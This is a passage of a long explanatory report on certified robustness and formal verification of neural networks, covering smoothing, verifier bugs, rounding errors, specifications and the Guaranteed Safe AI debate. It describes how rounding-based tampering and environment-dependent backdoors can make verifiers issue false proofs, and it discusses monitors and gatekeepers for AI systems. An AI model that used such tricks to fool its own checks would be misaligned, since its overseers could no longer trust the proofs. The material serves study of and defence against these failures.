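In 2019, one ImageNet certificate took 110 seconds on a graphics processor. On newer hardware, Lei and colleagues measured times from 6 seconds for a version of their own network to 52 minutes for a method that cleans each copy in several steps and takes repeated votes. A hospital could shorten the wait by spreading the copies over many processors, but it would still have to run thousands of predictions per patient.

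Several methods from 2026 reduce this computation by changing the guarantee. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) run the full procedure on only a few hundred unlabelled calibration images, then use conformal risk control to set a threshold for a quick check on later images. The check takes one prediction, plus 50 for the vote on the class, compared with 2,000 for full smoothing. Certified accuracy on ImageNet fell from 56.1% to 48.5% at a distance of 0.14, and from 47.6% to 28.0% at 0.5.

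The quick check limits how often, on average, the system approves an answer that an attacker has changed. The limit in these tests was 5%, and the measured rate at a distance of 0.14 was 2.3%. This marginal guarantee has the weaknesses described earlier for conformal prediction, although only the unaltered images have to resemble the calibration images. *RRISE* (2026) also uses conformal calibration, but trains a second network to predict the result of the vote.

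*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification nearly ten times as fast as ordinary smoothing. The method replaces much of the sampling with a calculation that treats the network as linear around each image. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues doesn't rely on this approximation, so a buyer should ask what happens to the certificate where the approximation is poor.

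Networks with a built-in limit on how fast their outputs can change can be certified without sampling. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained two such networks with two billion parameters each, one for short distances and one for longer ones. Both certify an image in a single pass, with no probability of error. On ImageNet, the first network's certified accuracy was 41.2% at a distance of 0.14 and the second's was 22.4% at a distance of 1, well below the best smoothing results.

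### Many pixels

The specifications in the previous section mostly limited the change to each colour value, while smoothing limits the total distance. The same limit per value allows a larger total distance in a larger image. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and changing each by one brightness step (1/255) moves the picture a distance of √150,528 / 255, or about 1.52. A smoothing certificate needs at least this radius to cover all such changes, and in the table only about 40% of images reach a radius of 1.5. For two brightness steps, the radius must be 3.04. At a radius of 3, the best system listed by Carlini and colleagues certified 23.4% of images.

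Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images can tolerate more noise. If the width and height double, averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise, so σ and the radius can double too. But changing every value by one brightness step also covers twice the distance, because the image has four times as many values. The permitted change per value therefore stays about the same.

### Text

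Software cannot add normally distributed noise to words, but it can delete words at random and take a vote among the model's answers for the shortened texts. The distance is then the number of words inserted, deleted or replaced. Zargarbashi and colleagues report results for CERT-ED, a 2024 method of this kind, used with the language model RoBERTa to sort news items into four topics. It classified 91.0% of the items correctly. Certified accuracy was 84.7% for one edit, 60.3% for three and 14.5% for five.

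*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies smoothing to a language model that looks for attacks in network traffic, adding noise to numerical features. The model chooses from a short list of answers, so repeated runs can produce a majority. A chatbot rarely writes the same paragraph twice, so its full answers would seldom produce a majority unless another program first grouped them by meaning.

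### Does a certificate make a system secure?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security, and that certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". The certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest image with a different prediction, though researchers often describe it as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Suppose an attacker alters a healthy patient's slide by a distance of 1, and the system then reports cancer with a certified radius of 0.6. The certificate is true of the altered slide, but the diagnosis is wrong. Cullen and colleagues also imagine a useless classifier that gives the same class 75% of the vote for every possible input, so that every input gets a certificate.

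They add that an attacker who can see the radius knows which nearby images are not worth trying, so only trusted users should see it. Attackers can also rotate an image or make changes that are small by a different measure of distance. Above all, they worry that the word "guarantee" will lead buyers to neglect other protections.

Zargarbashi and colleagues answer part of this by certifying the image the system receives, whether or not someone has altered it. If the attacker can move an image by at most 0.5 and the received slide has a certified radius of 0.6, the original slide must lie within that radius, so the smoothed classifier would have given it the same answer. The hospital still cannot tell whether anyone altered the slide, but it knows no alteration within the limit affected the result. In the earlier example, the attacker moved the slide by 1, which is outside the certified radius.

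Cullen and colleagues accept this reasoning when the attacker's limit is known, so the disagreement is mainly about whether anyone can know it. An attacker who can replace the whole file has no such limit.

An earlier paper, *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023), argues that certification has practical value. It treats resistance to attackers who can make only small changes as a minimal requirement for models in security-critical uses, and certification as a way to end the cycle of new attacks and defences. Defences without proofs have often failed when someone invented a stronger attack, whereas a certificate covers every attack within its radius, including future ones. Cullen and colleagues consider a similar objection, that partial protection is better than none, and reply that it can do harm if users mistake it for full protection. This is a good reason for vendors to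 state the radius and the type of change when they advertise certified robustness, but not a reason to avoid using certificates alongside other defences.

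## Does a proof about a model hold for the software that runs?

Verifiers usually prove properties of a function of real numbers. A hospital runs a program that approximates this function on a particular chip, using images produced by a scanner and processed by other software. The verifier is also a program and can have bugs. A proof therefore covers the hospital's predictions only if the verifier is right and none of these differences makes the proved property fail.

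### Rounding

Computers store most real numbers approximately, in a format called floating point. The common 32-bit version keeps 24 significant binary digits. Every whole number up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, fits exactly, but 16,777,217 does not, so the chip rounds it back down. This makes the order of addition matter:

(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

The 64-bit format gives 1 both ways and has the same problem only from 2⁵³ upwards. A unit in a neural network may add up thousands of products, in an order that depends on the chip, the software library and the number of images processed at once. The resulting differences are usually tiny, but some proofs succeed only by tiny margins.

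Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used such narrow margins to find counterexamples to a verifier's proofs. They took test images for which the complete verifier MIPVerify had proved local robustness, and darkened each one until the proof only just succeeded. Then they searched the permitted changes for an image that the real software classified differently, altering pixels by less than a millionth at a time. They tested 64 images with five standard ways of computing convolution, the network's main operation, and found a counterexample to MIPVerify's proof in 82 of the 320 cases. Winograd convolution, which is faster than the other four but rounds less accurately, accounted for 32 of them.

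Jia and Rinard had adjusted their images to lie at the edge of what the verifier could prove, but *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports counterexamples within the certified radius of unaltered test images.

Looser verifiers are harder to fool in this way. In the experiment, CROWN, the linear-bound method on which α,β-CROWN builds, proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digits but for none of the darkened ones, so there was no false proof to exploit. However, Jia and Rinard could also make CROWN's proofs fail when they designed the network as well as the image.

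*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) measures how much protection this looseness gives. The certificates come from a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the gap between the top score and another score can change as the image changes. If the gap is larger than L × ε, no image within distance ε can reverse the order of the two scores. For example, if L is 5 and the gap is 2, a move of 0.3 can shrink the gap by at most 1.5, so the class stays the same. The program Murray tested computes all this in exact fractions, and its developers had formally proved it correct.

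Counterexamples still existed for all three networks in the study, but only at distances of about two millionths or less. At the usual distances, such as 0.3 for handwritten digits, a search found none for any certified test image. Murray then tampered with the digit network by adding a million to every unit in its last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the next layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes practically cancel, but in floating point the large numbers leave rounding errors about a million times bigger than before. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The program still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, but the search now found counterexamples for 24 of those certified. After similar tampering with a network that classifies small photographs, 370 certificates were false, or 7.9% of the total.

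Murray fixes this by adding a bound on the rounding error to the required gap. In the example above, the gap would have to exceed 1.5 plus that bound. The new check rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted, and it takes milliseconds per image. It reduced certified accuracy only slightly on most of the networks tested. The loss was larger on the photographs, but measuring the rounding errors before deployment recovered most of it.

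### Networks that detect their surroundings

An attacker can also build a network whose behaviour depends on the computer. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, added a unit to a digit classifier that computes a sum like the one above, and connected it so that an unexpected result changes the predicted class. The accuracy of one such network depended on the software library, the processor and the number of images processed at once:

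| Library and processor | One image at a time | Ten at a time |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, ordinary processor | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| PyTorch, graphics processor | 0.11% | 98.11% |
| Flux, ordinary processor | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| Flux, graphics processor | 0.11% | 98.11% |

All ten verifier set-ups in the study detected this backdoor, because their bounds happened to include the harmful result. None detected a backdoor that reacts to precision instead of order. The network with that backdoor was 98.11% accurate at the precision the verifier used and 0.11% accurate at the other precision. None detected a harder version of the order backdoor either, although none of the eight environments in the table triggered it.

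Szász and colleagues conclude that no current verifier they know of is sound for deployed networks. This is strictly true, but the practical risk depends on who supplied the weights. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a sum by accident, and Murray's search found no false certificates at normal distances for untampered networks. Rounding should therefore be a minor concern for a hospital that trains its own classifier, unless a proof succeeds by a very small margin. The risk is greater if the hospital buys a classifier from an untrusted vendor. It could then ask for a proof that specifies the precision and order of the arithmetic, and run the model in exactly that way. Szász and colleagues note that bounds can be sound for the deployed network if the verifier follows the same fixed order and rounding rules.

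Rounding also makes it harder to judge counterexamples. In the 2025 verification competition, Kaulen and colleagues found that the same input could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. When they accepted counterexamples that missed by up to a millionth, the number of answers counted as wrong rose from 62 to 495, with 437 of them from one tool, SobolBox. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample whose outputs miss by up to 0.0001 gets full points, but it does not count against a tool that claims a proof, so two tools can get full points for opposite answers.

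### Bugs in the verifier

A false proof can go undetected in the competition, because nobody knows the right answers to most of its problems in advance. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) address this in *SoundnessBench* by training networks to contain hidden counterexamples. For each chosen input, they pick a random input nearby and train the network to misclassify it by a small margin, while training it to classify everything else in the neighbourhood correctly. They then run strong searches for counterexamples, some with 1,000 starting points and 5,000 steps each, and discard any problem where a search finds one.

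The benchmark contains 206 hidden, planted counterexamples in 26 small networks. Any claimed proof of a property that has one of these counterexamples must be wrong. The benchmark also includes ordinary problems with no planted counterexample, so that developers can't assume every property is false.

Three well-known verifiers made such errors: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. In one setting, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both reported proofs for all nine false properties of a network with average pooling, an operation that replaces blocks of numbers with their averages. Zhou and colleagues traced the errors to a software package that both tools use to compute bounds. The package treated the blocks as if they lay exactly side by side, which they did not in this case. Until the developers fixed the package, a buyer who checked one tool's result with the other would have got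 the same wrong answer.

Marabou's errors were on vision transformers and on one network with a different activation function. It reported proofs for 90% of one transformer's false properties and all of another's. Its developers suspected the connection to an outside solver, but the exact cause remains unknown. The same version had reported proofs for every vision transformer problem in the 2023 competition.

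The competition's SAT ReLU benchmark, which encodes logic puzzles as networks, also has known answers. Its developer generates 50 puzzles that have a solution and 50 that don't, so half the properties are true. In 2026, four tools answered all 100 correctly. SuperSimple, the deliberately basic verifier, made 14 errors, and CORA made one. However, each network has only one hidden layer of ReLUs, so the benchmark could not have revealed the bug in average pooling.

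Ladner and colleagues count the errors on the whole main track in 2026. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum had 58, and α,β-CROWN had one, on a new version of SoundnessBench. PyRAT, NNV and Vibecheck had none. The count includes cases where a tool reported a violation without a valid counterexample, so not every error was a false proof. A tool can also avoid errors by leaving hard problems unanswered. On SoundnessBench, PyRAT answered 21 of the 60 problems and α,β-CROWN answered 59 correctly.

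### Proofs that another program can check

A buyer does not have to trust a verifier that outputs a record of its reasoning, because a much simpler program can check the record. Anyone can already check a counterexample by running the network on it. Zhou and colleagues mention a verifier from 2022 that also produces proofs that can be checked independently.

The earlier proof that ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x) is at most 0.6 for x between −1 and 1 shows what such a record might contain. It would give the split at x = 0 and a few inequalities for each half. For x between −1 and 0, these are:

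- ReLU(x + 0.5) ≤ 0.5x + 0.5
- ReLU(x) ≥ 0
- x ≤ 0

Subtracting the second from the first gives an upper bound of 0.5x + 0.5, and adding half of the third reduces this to 0.5. The record for the other half would be similar. The checker confirms that each inequality is valid, that the sums are right and that the two halves cover the whole range. These checks don't depend on how the verifier chose the split or the multipliers, and most of the complicated code is for making those choices.

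A proof with more parts takes more storage and more computation to check. If a verifier split a problem into a million parts, it would have to store a calculation for each one, and the checker would have to repeat them all. The checker should also use exact or safely rounded arithmetic, which is slower than ordinary floating point. According to Zhou and colleagues, proof production is tied to a particular verifier, so it cannot be used to test most other tools. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring proofs from every competitor as a longer-term goal.

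Another approach is to prove that the verifier's code is correct. The exact-fraction program that Murray tested had such a proof but still issued false certificates. These were all true of the real-number network, so a checker for that network would have approved them too. Murray verified the theory behind the new rounding check with the proof checker Rocq, but the experiments used separate Python code without a correctness proof. Exact fractions also become very slow for larger networks, so Murray replaces them in the most computationally demanding step with 64-bit arithmetic that tracks its rounding error. This is orders of magnitude faster and still never underestimates the network's sensitivity.

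### Outside the proof

Vendors often quantise a network before installing it, which means storing its weights with fewer digits to save memory and time. If weights between −1 and 1 are stored in 8 bits, neighbouring values are about 0.008 apart, so rounding can change each weight by up to 0.004. For a unit with 1,000 inputs all equal to 1, the weighted sum could change by almost 4 in the worst case, though a typical change would be nearer 0.07. A proof about the original weights does not cover the quantised network. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* notes that verifiers designed for floating-point networks do not necessarily work for quantised ones.

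Verifying the quantised network can remove the rounding problem. If all the weights and signals are whole numbers and none exceeds the chip's limits, the order of addition doesn't change the result. Jia and Rinard recommend this as one way to make the verifier and the running software agree exactly. Quantisation doesn't make a network more robust, though. α,β-CROWN found many counterexamples for the competition's traffic sign networks, which restrict almost all their weights to +1 and −1.

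Compilers, which translate a network into instructions for a particular chip, may merge layers or replace one algorithm with another. These changes can alter the rounding even when the real-number function stays the same. Jia and Rinard warn that even a verifier that accounts for rounding may need changes to cover Winograd convolution or a chip with a less precise number format.

A slide scanner produces an image far larger than the network's input, so other software has to crop and shrink it. That software also adjusts the colours. Suppose a verifier has proved that the network's predicted class for a prepared image stays the same if each colour value changes by at most 2/255. If an update to the shrinking software changes one value by 3/255, the proof does not cover the new image, even though the slide and the network have not changed.

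Some competition problems include part of the sensor in the proof. For the MetaRoom benchmark, which covers small camera movements, the developers used a detailed three-dimensional map of a room to calculate the range of values each pixel can take as the camera moves. In another benchmark, an aircraft uses a camera to steer along a taxiway. The developers connected the steering network to an image generator, so the proof can be stated in terms of the aircraft's position and heading instead of pixels. Two other inputs to the generator represent changes in the surroundings. Such a proof applies to the real aircraft only as far as the generator's images match the camera's, and checking that requires real photographs.

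Sometimes the verified network is a simplified replacement for the one in use. Ladner and colleagues describe a database index that originally used several networks, the first of which chose the next one to run. Verifiers could not easily handle that choice, so the benchmark's developers trained one larger network to replace them. The competition's object detector also has a much smaller core than the original, YOLOv2. These replacements are reasonable for comparing verifiers, but a buyer should check that a vendor's proof applies to the network in the product.

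### Proving which model ran

The zero-knowledge proofs described earlier can show which network produced an output while the vendor keeps the weights secret. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) explains the tools that make this possible.

The vendor's commitment must tie the vendor to the weights without revealing anything about them. The proof software encodes lists of numbers as polynomials, so a claim such as "this layer's outputs equal its weights times its inputs" becomes a claim that two polynomials are identical. Two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than a million points. If a random challenge picks one of 10⁷⁵ possible points, the chance that a false claim passes is at most 10⁻⁶⁹. The vendor commits to the polynomials before the challenge is chosen, so it cannot adapt them to it. Random masking keeps the values at the chosen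 point from revealing the weights.

A ReLU is not a polynomial, so the software uses a table of permitted input and output pairs, such as (−2, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1). It then proves that each pair in the computation appears in the table, without revealing which entry it matches. All the numbers must be whole, so the software scales and rounds them. The proof is therefore about a quantised network. If the vendor's normal service runs the floating-point version, its answers may occasionally differ from those of the quantised network.

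Zhong and colleagues prove that a network with secret weights is locally robust for a given image. Their system, PANDA, runs CROWN outside the cryptographic proof to find the linear bounds. It then proves only that the bounds are valid, which takes much less computation than proving every step of the search. For a ReLU, for example, it is enough to check the two ends of a range, because a straight line that is at or above the graph at both ends is at or above it everywhere in between. PANDA extends this idea to curved activation functions and needs four such comparisons for each pair of bounds.

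For a network with 2.9 million parameters, PANDA takes five minutes to generate a proof and ten seconds to check it. Zhong and colleagues compare this with earlier work on proving fairness, which could handle only about 100 parameters. But the language model whose individual outputs Attestable can prove is about 10,000 times larger than PANDA's network. Each PANDA proof also covers only one image, so proofs for 1,000 test images would take about three and a half days on one machine. And PANDA cannot prove properties for which CROWN's linear bounds are too loose, because CROWN doesn't split problems into parts.

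If the vendor uses the same commitment for both kinds of proof, the hospital can learn that the declared model produced the cancer report and would have given the same answer for every similar image. The proofs don't show that the report is correct. The hospital also can't inspect the weights for a backdoor like those of Szász and colleagues. A backdoor that depends on rounding would have no effect in the proof's whole-number arithmetic, but it could still work if the vendor's everyday service used floating point.

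## Is the property that can be proved the one that matters?

If the verifier has no bugs and the hospital runs exactly the verified network, the network meets its specification. This helps patients only if the specification describes something they need. Engineers can often write such a specification when a network's inputs are physical measurements, but for images and text they mostly settle for local robustness.

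### When the inputs are measurements

Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft equipment, has built networks that predict the remaining useful life of a mechanical part, such as a bearing. *Benchmark* (Kirov and Rollini, 2024) offers this task as a test problem for verifiers. Each of the three networks takes 400 to 800 numbers as input, mostly sensor readings from successive moments. An airline could use the prediction to replace parts when they wear out instead of on a fixed schedule, but a prediction that is too high could leave a worn bearing in service.

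Kaulen and colleagues list three kinds of property for these networks:

- Robustness: if 2 to 16 of the inputs change by up to a set amount, which ranges from 5% to 40%, the estimate must stay close to what it was.
- Monotonicity: if readings shift in one direction by 5% to 20%, the estimate must move the right way, for example down when the shift indicates more wear.
- If-then ranges: if the inputs lie within certain ranges, the estimate must lie within an expected range.

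An engineer can justify these properties without knowing how the network works, because sensors are noisy and bearings don't repair themselves. In the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 23 of the 62 properties, but the networks are not necessarily at fault. If 16 readings change by 40%, the cause may be damage rather than noise, and then the estimate should change.

An engineer would want the robustness and monotonicity properties to hold for all realistic readings. *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2024) replaces each general requirement with local ones, which apply only near points that a program picks at random from the test data. The paper leaves the error this introduces to future work. Each proof gives a deductive guarantee for one neighbourhood, but together the proofs cover only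 a sample of the situations the network could meet.

An if-then property can cover a whole region if someone can describe it. Suppose two temperature sensors on an aircraft, each with a scale from 0 to 1, always agree to within 0.1. A separate range for each sensor gives a square, but 81% of that square is combinations of readings that never occur. A verifier might find a counterexample among them. In *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace*, Liu proposes describing the operational domain (the conditions under which a system is declared fit for use) with a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains a given set of points. In this example, the hull would leave out the impossible combinations.

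Physics provides a fuller specification for power grids. In one competition benchmark, neural networks predict how to run a grid for a given demand. The net power at each point must match the flow in the lines connected to it, and every line, generator and voltage must stay within its limits. The benchmark builds these constraints into the neural network, so that it outputs the size of any violation. The verifier must then prove that the worst violation is tolerable. A plan could still pass this test and cost far more than necessary.

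### Robustness as a substitute

The corresponding rule for the tissue classifier would be "if the image shows cancer, report cancer". But nobody has a formula for which images show cancer, or for which views from a car's camera contain a pedestrian. Local robustness avoids the need for such a formula by starting from one image and assuming that every image within a chosen distance of it belongs to the same class.

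A robust answer can still be wrong. Certified accuracy counts only correct answers, but measuring it requires images with known diagnoses. For a new patient, the certificate doesn't show whether the answer is correct.

The assumption about neighbouring images fails if the distance is too large. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, changing each pixel by up to 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey. A classifier robust at this distance for both a handwritten 3 and a handwritten 8 would have to give the grey image both labels. Even at 0.4, someone could close the loops of a 3 with faint strokes and fade the original strokes until they are nearly as faint.

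In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues made changes of this kind to test images. The changes were small enough for the networks to be provably robust to them, but people labelled the altered images differently. The networks kept their original labels, as the proofs guaranteed, and were now wrong. Tramèr and colleagues also found that defences against ordinary adversarial examples make networks worse at detecting such changes.

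In medicine, the usual measures of distance between images can poorly match what a pathologist looks for. Suppose a small cluster of abnormal cells covers 10 by 10 pixels, or 300 colour values, and each value differs from normal tissue by 0.1. Erasing the cluster changes the image by a Euclidean distance of 0.1 × √300, or about 1.7. Brightening a whole 224-by-224 image by two steps out of 255, which nobody would notice, changes it by 3.04. A classifier that is robust at a distance of 2 must therefore give the same answer with and without the cluster, but its guarantee does not cover the harmless change in brightness.

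### When classes overlap

Ruihan Zhang and Jun Sun argued in 2024 that overlap between classes limits the certified accuracy of any network. They start from the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve given the true distribution of the data.

Imagine that half of all samples are benign and half are malignant, and that the only evidence is the size of the cell nuclei on a scale from 0 to 1. Benign samples are spread evenly from 0 to 0.6 and malignant ones from 0.4 to 1. A third of all samples fall in the overlap between 0.4 and 0.6, where both diagnoses are equally likely. The best possible classifier misclassifies half of these, so its accuracy is 83.3%.

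If each answer must also stay the same when the size changes by up to 0.05, a classifier that switches from "benign" to "malignant" at 0.5 has no robust answers between 0.45 and 0.55. One sixth of all samples lie in this range, and the classifier labels half of them correctly. Certified accuracy is therefore at most 83.3% − 8.3% = 75%. Moving the switching point within the overlap loses as much on one side as it gains on the other, so no other classifier can do better.

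Zhang and Sun estimated a limit of 67.49% for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The best published result for changes of up to 2/255 rose from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023. One network in the 2026 verification competition has since reached 66.0%, with another 6.6% of the images undecided. If a faster verifier could prove robustness for about a quarter of those, the network would exceed the estimated limit.

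That would not refute the theorem, because the limit depends on how much the classes really overlap, which for photographs has to be estimated from a finite sample. The estimated limit is probably too low. The best ordinary classifiers get more than 99% of CIFAR-10 images right, so the classes overlap very little in the original photographs. People cannot see a change of 2/255, so they should recognise the altered photographs about as well as the originals. The training methods and the verifiers therefore probably cause most of the gap between 66% and 99%. Overlap could matter more for tissue, where benign and malignant cells sometimes look alike and pathologists disagree.

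### Richer specifications

Some specifications cover meaningful changes to a scene instead of pixel-by-pixel changes. In one competition benchmark, a generator network draws the view from a car with another vehicle ahead, given the distance to that vehicle and four numbers that control the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier has to prove that the estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator, for every combination of inputs within a small range. This property is much closer to what a driver needs than robustness to noise. But the developers trained the two networks together, so both could have the same error about how large a car looks at 20 metres, and the proof would not reveal it.

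In another benchmark, a generator slants handwritten digits, and the classifier must be right for every slant within a range. The safeNLP benchmark depends on the assumption that its reworded sentences, produced partly by the language model Vicuna, keep their original meaning. As with pixels, somebody has to decide which changes should leave the answer the same.

A specification can also leave out an important kind of error. In the object-detection benchmark, a proof succeeds if at least one of the network's boxes still identifies the object with enough confidence, even if another box marks a pedestrian who isn't there.

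Fairness can be specified without knowing the right answer in each case. In 2012, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed that a model should treat similar people similarly. The credit check that NNV3 can carry out tests the simplest version of this, where two applicants differ only in a sensitive attribute such as sex. A verifier can analyse two copies of the network together and look for a pair of such applicants who get different outputs. Unlike a local robustness check, this check can cover every possible applicant.

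The exact wording matters here too. Suppose a bank computes the score

ReLU(2 × income − debt + 0.1a)

where a is 0 for one sex and 1 for the other. A ReLU never increases the difference between two inputs, so changing a changes the score by at most 0.1. This is a valid proof that the scores are nearly equal for all applicants. But if the bank lends at a score of 1, someone for whom 2 × income − debt is 0.95 gets the loan only if a is 1. The bank could delete a from the formula, which makes the proof trivial, and then add the applicant's occupation, which might reveal much of the same information. Whether two people in different occupations count as similar is a legal and moral question that a verifier can't answer.

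### A model of the world

The most ambitious proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), would extend the specification from a network's outputs to their consequences. It calls for AI systems to have a quantitative safety guarantee with three components. The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes, or proves an upper limit on the probability of failure.

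Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component. World models range from none, through learned simulators that nobody can inspect, to models that experts have fully audited or derived from the laws of physics. Specifications range from the impressions of human judges to a complete description of what people might want. Only the top three of the 11 levels for verifiers give strong guarantees, and ordinary testing is near the bottom.

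One of their suggestions is to specify the behaviour of the whole car instead of the camera network, which partly avoids the need for a formula for "pedestrian". "Do not hit anything" is a statement about positions and speeds, so it doesn't require a definition of what a pedestrian looks like. The proof then needs a premise about what the camera network will detect, and the evidence for that premise has to come from data.

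People's behaviour is hard to predict, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model could list the things a person might do, without assigning probabilities. The verifier must prove safety for each one. This makes the guarantee more reliable but harder to obtain. For example, if the model allows any pedestrian to leap in front of a self-driving car at any moment, it may be impossible to prove the car safe unless it hardly moves.

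The proposal includes a calculation of how errors in the world model weaken a guarantee. If the probability that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is 0.1%, this lower bound is about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000. To keep it at 99% for 1,000 steps, ε must be no more than about one in 100,000.

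For medical diagnosis, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a model of the human body and a specification that the system should "precisely diagnose diseases". A good enough model would supply the premise about patients that a proof about the tissue classifier alone cannot. But they give no formula for the model or the specification, and the specification mostly restates the goal.

### Can anyone build such a model?

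Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to machines in the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the proofs did not cover the physical landing, or even a faulty transistor in the computer. According to Dickson, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for around 20% of the risk. On these figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

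Dickson argues that some harms are too complicated to model. The main example is a proof that a DNA synthesiser cannot make anything dangerous. Precisely predicting what a new virus does to people would require simulating the human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. Researchers would also need to measure the body's starting state, and a map of one millionth of a human brain already took up 1.4 petabytes. Other harms are hard even to define. A genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context, so a rule against false statements would not prevent all misinformation.

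A commenter on Dickson's essay objects that the original proposal was narrower. Dalrymple and colleagues write about synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. That requirement is much easier to meet than never making anything harmful, but it protects against less, since a new pathogen would not be among them.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the proposal's co-authors, argues mainly that a world model can be incomplete and still be reliable, as long as it includes everything that could really happen. For example, a model that states only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees can be used to prove that a part which melts at 60 will not melt, without predicting the exact temperature.

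The reply applies the same idea to viruses. To show that a virus cannot infect people, one could check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and prove that no pair lets the virus in. This would avoid simulating a body, but it would also ban some useful gene therapies. The approach improves on Dickson's version of the problem, but the list of ways into a cell must be complete, which only biological research can establish. The check would also miss DNA that causes harm without infecting anyone, such as the instructions for a toxin.

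In case the world model is wrong, the reply recommends a monitor that compares its predictions with what happens and switches to a simpler backup controller when they diverge. The verifier can then prove, a couple of steps ahead, that the backup could still bring the system to safety, instead of having to prove that the main controller is safe forever. A comment on the reply calls the claim that useful models of this kind are feasible "risible", and adds that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. The objection to monitoring is weak, because the guarantee depends on the world model and the monitor tests whether that model still fits. The objection about feasibility is harder to answer without working examples in complicated settings.

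Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, argues that a world model only moves the problem, since someone still has to show that the model matches reality. The co-author replies that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit so others can inspect them. Both points seem right, because critics can see what to test once an assumption is written down, but it may still be false.

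Hatfield-Dodds also considers networks with even a few billion parameters far too large to verify. That is still true for most questions about ordinary language models, but Hu and colleagues certified image classifiers with two billion parameters by designing them to be certifiable, although only for local robustness.

The two sides disagree less about where the method could work. The reply accepts that the method is unsuitable for chatbots, because language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. It suggests applying the method to power grids, supply chains and other systems that science already describes well. Dickson expects formal methods to keep improving cars, drones and critical software, but not to guarantee that a car will never crash.

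They also disagree about how much AI will help. Dickson accepts that AI can speed up the search for proofs, but sees little sign that it can build the models or write the specifications. The co-author replies that AI's success rate on miniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems, rose from 26% to 63% in a single year. AI has improved much further since. But these problems come with exact mathematical statements, which "harm" lacks. The co-author expects AI assistants to draft parts of a model and suggest cases its human authors have overlooked, while people check the result.

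### What Britain's programme changed

ARIA has put £59 million behind Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple designed and that began in mid-2024. Its original aims were to show that advanced AI could run valuable physical systems under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

Much of that plan has changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the programme stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI because general models had improved so quickly that they would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities. The £18 million for that part went to software tools for modelling and proof. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of funding for AI in physical systems, although the first-round projects could finish. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded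 AI* page, one first-round team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved. It is now developing AI tools with companies.

In May 2026 the new director, Nora Ammann, published a revised plan. In *Safeguarded AI*, she judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and makes cybersecurity the first application. Dalrymple had suggested a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems. An earlier American programme had shown that verified software, including software on a helicopter, could withstand sustained attacks by expert testers, but proofs for large systems took too much human work. ARIA hopes that AI agents can do most of that work before its own programme ends in 2027.

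This brings the programme closer to proofs about code, which Dickson thought were achievable. It is only weak evidence that Dickson was right about world models, because ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and still intends to return to physical systems. Specifications are also easiest to write for software, since a programmer can define exactly which messages a firewall should block.

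Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend more and more on the specifications and the assumptions around them. Part of the programme therefore develops tools that show people edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, so they can check whether a specification means what they intended before anyone relies on the proof.

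## Can testing show that failures are rare enough?

Evidence that a self-driving car's camera network reliably detects people has to come from testing. A short test will reveal dangerous mistakes if they are common, but showing that they are extremely rare takes a very long test, even if no mistakes occur during it.

### The rule of three

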